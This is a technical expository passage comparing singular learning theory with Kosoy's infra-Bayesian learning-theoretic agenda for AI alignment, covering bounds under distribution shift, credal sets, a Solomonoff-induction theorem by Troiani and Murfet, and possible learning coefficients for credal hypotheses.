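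Another commenter on Skalse's criticism suggested why λ might track simplicity in neural networks. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner uses four, the spare unit leaves some parameters free, which lowers λ. Simple truths are then easier to learn. Skalse answered that this assumes what needs explaining, because it works only if small networks describe the world well.

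Skalse explains generalization by the fact that the parameters of a neural network map mostly to simple functions, so a learner that fits the data will probably find a simple one. He thinks this makes the machinery of singular learning theory unnecessary. According to a further reply, his argument has a similar gap, because any simple mapping from parameters to functions, including that of ordinary polynomials, must give little weight to very complicated functions, so something else must explain why neural networks do better.

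Skalse also argued that generalization with unlimited data was never mysterious. Classical theory bounds it using the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way. With enough data, a learner that fits its sample as well as it can is almost certain to do nearly as well as the best function in its class, whatever the distribution. This guarantee is much weaker than Watanabe's at realistic sample sizes, because a network that can fit random labels has an enormous VC dimension. The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, so it can be much smaller than the worst case. But Watanabe's formula describes the limit as the sample grows, and Skalse's puzzle is about samples that are small for the size of the network.

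### Theorems for a changed distribution

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes two sources of error on new inputs. Ordinary generalization theory covers the difference between a training sample and the distribution P it came from. Moving to a new distribution Q adds a second error term, and bounding it requires an explicit assumption about how P and Q are related.

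One such assumption is that the new distribution contains nothing very rare in training. If the correct labelling rule stays the same and no kind of input is more than 20 times as common under Q as under P, the forecast's average divergence from the truth can grow by a factor of at most 20, for example from 0.01 nats in training to 0.2 nats afterwards. In singular learning theory, the average divergence in training is the approximation gap plus about λ/n, so the factor applies to both parts. When the training data contain no yellow apples, the ratio of Q to P is infinite and the bound is useless.

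Watanabe worked on this problem long before the alignment researchers took up his theory. He and his colleagues derived an upper bound on a Bayesian learner's error when the training and test distributions differ, in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe et al., 2007). They found that terms that are negligible when the distributions match can become important when they differ. This makes sense, because two parameters that are almost equivalent on the training inputs may differ greatly on the new ones.

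A newer result drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), a post from an AI interpretability company, uses the same reasoning that bounds a Bayesian's regret by the logarithm of one over a prior weight. Let w* be any parameter, and let V*(ε) be the fraction of the prior on parameters whose log probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input. Over n observations,

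expected total loss of the learner ≤ expected total loss of w* + log(1/V*(ε)) + nε.

The inputs can come from anywhere, in any order, and n need not be large. But the parameters counted in V*(ε) must agree with w* on all inputs, whereas singular learning theory requires them to be close only on average over the training distribution. The stricter condition makes V*(ε) smaller and the bound looser. Goodfire leaves open whether V*(ε) shrinks as a power of ε, which would give an analogue of λ for new distributions, and whether anyone can estimate it for real networks.

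The bound is on the total loss of a learner that keeps learning. Suppose the network that favours colour by a million to one now sees yellow apples, with labels that are still right 90% of the time. Each correct label multiplies the odds for the shape rule by 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. A Bayesian learner starting from the same odds needs about eight labelled yellow apples, on average, to reach even odds, or about 16 if the odds start at 10¹² to one. That is a quick recovery, but a network whose training has ended doesn't recover at all. The bound still holds if the learner makes its mistakes just after the change, when they may matter most.

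Credal sets offer another way to prepare for a change. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) builds one from several environments, which supply different inputs, and several labellers, who may disagree about the correct answers. The bound on how much worse a predictor can do depends on the set's *diameter*, the largest distance between two of its members. The diameter is at least as large as the greater of the two sources of uncertainty, so if two hospitals have very different patients, getting their doctors to agree on diagnoses won't make the set small. The set also covers only mixtures of the environment and labeller combinations used to build it, so a third hospital may fall outside it.

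Kosoy and Pathak discuss a related approach in which an adversary chooses a new distribution over inputs every round, but can't make any input too common relative to a fixed distribution. The distributions it may choose form a credal set. Learning is then about as easy as from independent samples, even when the learner is compared with the best hypothesis in hindsight. But this learner knows the credal set in advance, while an infra-Bayesian learner has to discover which credal set applies.

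Infra-Bayesian regret bounds are designed to allow the distribution to change, provided that a partial hypothesis stays true. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car. Unknown objects keep entering the range of its sensors, and the kinds of objects may vary between days and places in complicated ways. A partial hypothesis can leave this variation unspecified and still constrain how the objects move.

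The guarantee does not require the learner to know in advance which hypotheses will stay true after a change. In the apple problem, the hypothesis that colour predicts the label is true while the apples are red. Suppose yellow ones arrive after 10,000 rounds and the whole run lasts 11,000. The colour hypothesis is then false for the run as a whole, and the guarantee depends on hypotheses such as the one about shape. The bound allows a regret of about √T, which is roughly 105 here. Each yellow apple that the learner calls a lemon adds 0.8 to the regret on average, so it could mislabel about 130 of them and still satisfy the bound.

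Most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning is closer to the usual separation between training and deployment. The agent learns in a simulation and must then cope with any real environment within a fixed distance of it. Appel and Kosoy reject this setting because it needs an accurate simulation that the learner can represent exactly. Their agent learns from the real environment, so their theorem covers changes that happen while the agent is still receiving feedback, but not new conditions that a policy faces after developers have trained, frozen and deployed it.

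## Researchers' positions and attempts to connect the two theories

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a status report on her research programme, Kosoy calls singular learning theory "another interesting approach" to the theory of deep learning. She suspects that deep learning relies on the kind of rich but tractable prior she is looking for, so a theory of deep learning could help her programme. She gives it low priority because many academics already work on it, and because a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable. Filan and Murfet discussed the same worry on AXRP in 2024.

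This division of labour leaves non-realizability to Kosoy's research programme. She lists deep learning theory under the problem of limited computing power. Her entries under non-realizability are infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, agnostic reinforcement learning and the special properties of priors that favour simplicity.

### Why Kosoy starts with agents

An agent that follows Bayes's rule perfectly does well on average over the environments in its prior. Kosoy objects that we live in only one environment, which isn't in the prior, so a good average gives little reason to expect good results here. She wants a *frequentist guarantee*, meaning that the learner approaches optimal behaviour in every environment that meets stated assumptions. Such a guarantee would also specify how much data the learner needs. For example, it could help show whether an AI system has enough information to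 learn human values in a practical amount of time.

She also has a more general argument for studying agents, which applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands, such as learning about a world too complex to represent. An AI system without that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. A system with it is probably misaligned, because few possible systems have the right goals and its designers don't know how that part works. The argument depends heavily on how rare the right goals are. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce them fairly often, or expects tests to catch the failures, will see less need for a complete theory.

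Kosoy and Pathak describe alignment as a learning problem with many agents, some of them AI systems acting for their users. Each agent has only partial information about the others' goals and behaviour. Realizability is especially doubtful here because an agent may have to learn about others as complex as itself. However, Pathak is unsure when it hurts a learner to be unable to simulate its environment. Learning may not require an exact simulation. For instance, the motion of a die is very complicated, but a gambler who can't measure the throw loses nothing by giving each face a probability of one sixth.

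### Why others start with trained networks

Researchers in singular learning theory start with the systems that developers already train. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes two uses for a theory that relates training data to the structure inside a network. It could help people choose data that produce the behaviour they want before training, and interpret what the network has learned afterwards. Kosoy also thinks that theory and experiment work best together, and both she and Hoogland compare the theory they want to the physics of heat engines. Hoogland can measure existing networks, but nobody has built the agents that Kosoy's theory describes.

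They also treat realizability as a technical condition to relax, while Kosoy considers it one of the main reasons for having a new theory. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, calls the assumption "not very realistic" and says that researchers can sometimes remove it, "but not always (yet)".

The UK government's AI Security Institute includes questions from both programmes in its research agenda. Its *Learning Theory* asks whether local learning coefficients, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. It also asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest available hardware, using a prior over simple hypotheses that makes planning efficient. This second question comes from Kosoy, but concerns computation rather than credal sets. Another question is how to extend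 theories of training to reinforcement learning, where the data change as the policy improves. Elliott and colleagues' work on regret partly answers this last question.

### A preference for theories that can be tested

One alignment researcher who has compared the two programmes directly admires the philosophy behind infra-Bayesianism but thinks the theory rests on too many speculative assumptions, and points out that nobody has a working example of the agents it describes. The researcher had earlier dismissed singular learning theory for similar reasons. An experiment by Vaintrob and a colleague on a network that learned modular addition changed the researcher's mind. The estimated learning coefficient rose when the loss fell, as singular learning theory predicted.

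That evidence now looks weaker, because Vaintrob himself uses this kind of network in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* as an example of where the singular approximation fails.

The same researcher concedes that singular learning theory had little to offer on reinforcement learning at the time and handles unrealizable truths badly, but expects it to handle them eventually because neural networks often learn well in unrealizable settings. A theory of those networks could still fail there, however. The researcher hopes to keep Kosoy's method of proving bounds on regret and apply it to real deep learning systems. Eventually, a theorem that treats the brain and an AI system as two learning machines might limit how far the system's goals can differ from the person's.

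Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed developing safer AI technology that companies might adopt. In a discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that a version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would probably be a change to their training that made them generalize more cautiously, and that few of the theorems would then carry over. Kosoy replied that she doesn't see building a safer language-model agent as a viable route to alignment, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising.

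She said she wants a theory that exists and is usable in the way information theory is, even if many questions remain open. She also thinks it is more likely than not that more than 15 years remain. Her order of work makes sense if she is right, but it is much riskier if powerful systems arrive within a few years and resemble today's networks.

### Singular integrals inside the Solomonoff distribution

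A reader who reviewed *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expected the two programmes to benefit each other, especially through ideas related to Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses. Troiani and Murfet have since proved a theorem about this mixture (*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, 2026).

A universal computer can run any program. The *Solomonoff distribution* M gives each string z the probability that such a computer's output begins with z when its program consists of random bits. Random bits are more likely to form a short program than a long one, so strings with short programs get higher probabilities. The total log loss from predicting z with M is −log M(z).

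M is a sum over programs, whereas singular learning theory uses an integral over continuous parameters. This integral, Z_n, is the probability that the learner's prior and model assign to the whole sample, and −log Z_n is the free energy. Troiani and Murfet connect the sum to the integral by writing a program that approximates the integral as it runs.

If a coin's bias has a uniform prior on the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, the program uses random bits to choose one half of this interval, then one half of that half, and so on. Before toss t, it keeps halving until the remaining uncertainty about the bias can change the log probability of the toss by at most 1/t². It then generates the toss using the bias at the centre of the current piece. By the tenth toss, the program has chosen one of 512 pieces, each about 0.001 wide, and by the hundredth, one of 32,768.

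The errors 1/t² add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however many tosses there are. The probability that the program produces a given sequence is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of Z_n. The program doesn't need n as an input. Specifying n would typically take about log n nats, which is as large as the effect Troiani and Murfet want to find.

M includes this program, so for every string z,

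−log M(z) ≤ −log Z_n + C,

where C is the length of the program in nats plus 1.64. Watanabe's formula for the free energy then gives

−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ n·Ln(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a random term that stays bounded in probability,

where Xⁿ is the whole sample. The learning coefficient thus appears in a bound on a quantity defined purely by programs.

### Does the theorem need a realizable truth?

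The inequality between M and Z_n holds for every string, so it doesn't require a true hypothesis or independent data, and it covers even the coin tosses in doubling blocks. The version with λ requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, a noise condition called relatively finite variance, and some technical conditions, but the true distribution can lie outside the model. Troiani and Murfet got the idea for their program from an earlier theorem about codes that first describe a distribution and then encode the data with it. That theorem does assume that the model contains the true distribution.

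The model must also have finitely many outcomes, and no outcome's probability may come arbitrarily close to zero. The navigation device with normally distributed readings would qualify only if its readings were rounded and restricted to a finite range.

Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The best bias in the model is 0.8, and the approximation gap is 0.037 nats per toss. After 10,000 tosses, the upper bound on M's excess loss over the truth is about 367 nats from this gap, plus about 9 nats for learning and a constant. The learning term uses λ = 1 because the best bias is at the edge of the allowed range and the loss rises linearly from there. But M also includes a short program for a coin with a bias of 0.9, so its expected excess loss never exceeds a fixed constant and can be far below the theorem's bound.

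The example also shows why the theorem doesn't solve Kosoy's problem. M can handle a truth outside the coin model because its own hypothesis class is enormous, but no real computer can run M. *Proof idea*, a 2025 post by Lucius Bushnaq, considers something closer to a real learner. It sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. Such a learner would predict about as well as any of those programs, but Bushnaq warned readers not to take the early sketch too seriously.

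Kosoy is interested in Solomonoff's prior for another reason. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showing that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a computable, deterministic part of a sequence even when the rest is uncomputable. For example, if every even-numbered bit is zero, it learns this however complicated the odd-numbered bits are. A single Bayesian mixture can therefore learn some partial regularities without credal sets. Kosoy lists as open problems whether this extends to regularities that involve chance, and whether it can benefit agents that act as well as predict.

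### Writing an approximation gap as an infra-Bayesian belief

Kosoy also proposes a link between infra-Bayesianism and agnostic learning, though singular learning theory is closer to agnostic learning than infra-Bayesianism is. An agnostic bound for reinforcement learning would have one term that grows sublinearly with time, as in the realizable case, and another proportional to both time and the distance between the truth and the hypothesis class. As far as Kosoy can tell, an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent needn't satisfy such a bound. Watanabe's total loss has the same two-part structure, with λ log n for learning and n·D(q||p0) for the distance between the truth and the model class.

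Her solution is to turn each exact hypothesis into an infradistribution. Suppose a hypothesis gives the bus a probability of 0.9 of being on time. The infradistribution also allows every other probability ν, but adds a constant b equal to the distance between ν and 0.9. The value of taking the bus is the minimum of ν + |ν − 0.9|, which is still 0.9. What an agent that meets the standard is guaranteed to earn falls by the distance between the hypothesis and the truth. If the bus is really on time with probability 0.85, then b is 0.05, and the agent must earn at least 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 per trip.

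An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore have an agnostic guarantee. This doesn't extend Watanabe's formulas to infra-Bayesian agents, because the construction doesn't show how fast the agent learns or how many hypotheses are nearly optimal.

### Could credal sets have a learning coefficient?

Troiani and Murfet, like Watanabe, define λ for families of exact distributions. They also describe it using a tree of smaller and smaller cells in the parameter space. If we keep only the cells that contain a parameter with excess loss below t, their total prior weight shrinks roughly as t^λ. This description needs only a prior and a loss, so in principle the parameters could stand for credal sets. Which loss to use is an open question, and different choices give different coefficients.

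Suppose the chance of rain varies between 0.30 and 0.45, perhaps in response to the forecasts. Each hypothesis is that the chance lies between a and b, for some a and b below one half, and the prior over these pairs is uniform. If we use the obvious loss, the distance from the true chance to the interval, then every interval that contains the range from 0.30 to 0.45 has zero loss, however wide it is. Together these intervals have positive prior weight, so λ is 0 and the theory cannot distinguish between them.

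One loss that penalizes vagueness is the log loss that each hypothesis guarantees, with false hypotheses excluded. If a hypothesis is true, an agent that forecasts b has an expected loss of at most the entropy of b. The best true hypotheses have b = 0.45 and any a up to 0.30. Raising b by a small amount δ raises the guaranteed loss by about 0.2δ, so the weight of nearly optimal hypotheses shrinks in proportion to the tolerance, which makes λ equal to 1.

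Excluding every false hypothesis is strict, since forecasting 0.44 is nearly as good as forecasting 0.45. We could instead score each hypothesis by the worst expected log loss of its forecast b over the true range. The excess loss is then approximately quadratic around 0.45, so λ is 1/2.

This last choice gives a useful bound. Let V(ε) be the prior weight of hypotheses whose forecasts come within ε of the best guaranteed loss. Over n days, the expected total loss of a Bayesian mixture of the forecasts exceeds that guarantee by at most log(1/V(ε)) + nε, however the chance of rain varies within the true interval. With ε = 1/n, this bound is ½ log n plus a constant, or about 4.6 nats plus a constant after 10,000 days. The bound doesn't need independent data. However, the learner is an ordinary mixture of forecasts, and the true interval only sets the benchmark.

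Decisions are harder because an agent doesn't see what its other actions would have led to. In linear bandits, worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as √T, so regret can't be λ log T in general. Kosoy cites a result by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy in which a bandit learner's regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how much there is to learn. Replacing the entropy with λ log T might give a regret of roughly √(λT log T), but this would need a proof.

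Even such a result would not extend to all problems with several steps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that must guess a password, much like the adversary's secret sequence of left and right choices. A sequence of twenty choices takes 20 bits to describe, but guessing it takes about half a million attempts on average. A coefficient based on prior weight measures the length of the description, so it can't by itself limit the number of attempts.

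The infra-Bayesian update raises another difficulty, because its weights can depend on payoffs as well as on how well a hypothesis predicts the data, as in the urn example. In singular learning theory, a parameter's weight depends on how well it predicts the data, so λ doesn't depend on payoffs. A coefficient based on infra-Bayesian weights might change whenever the designer changes the payoffs, even if the world and the hypotheses stay the same.
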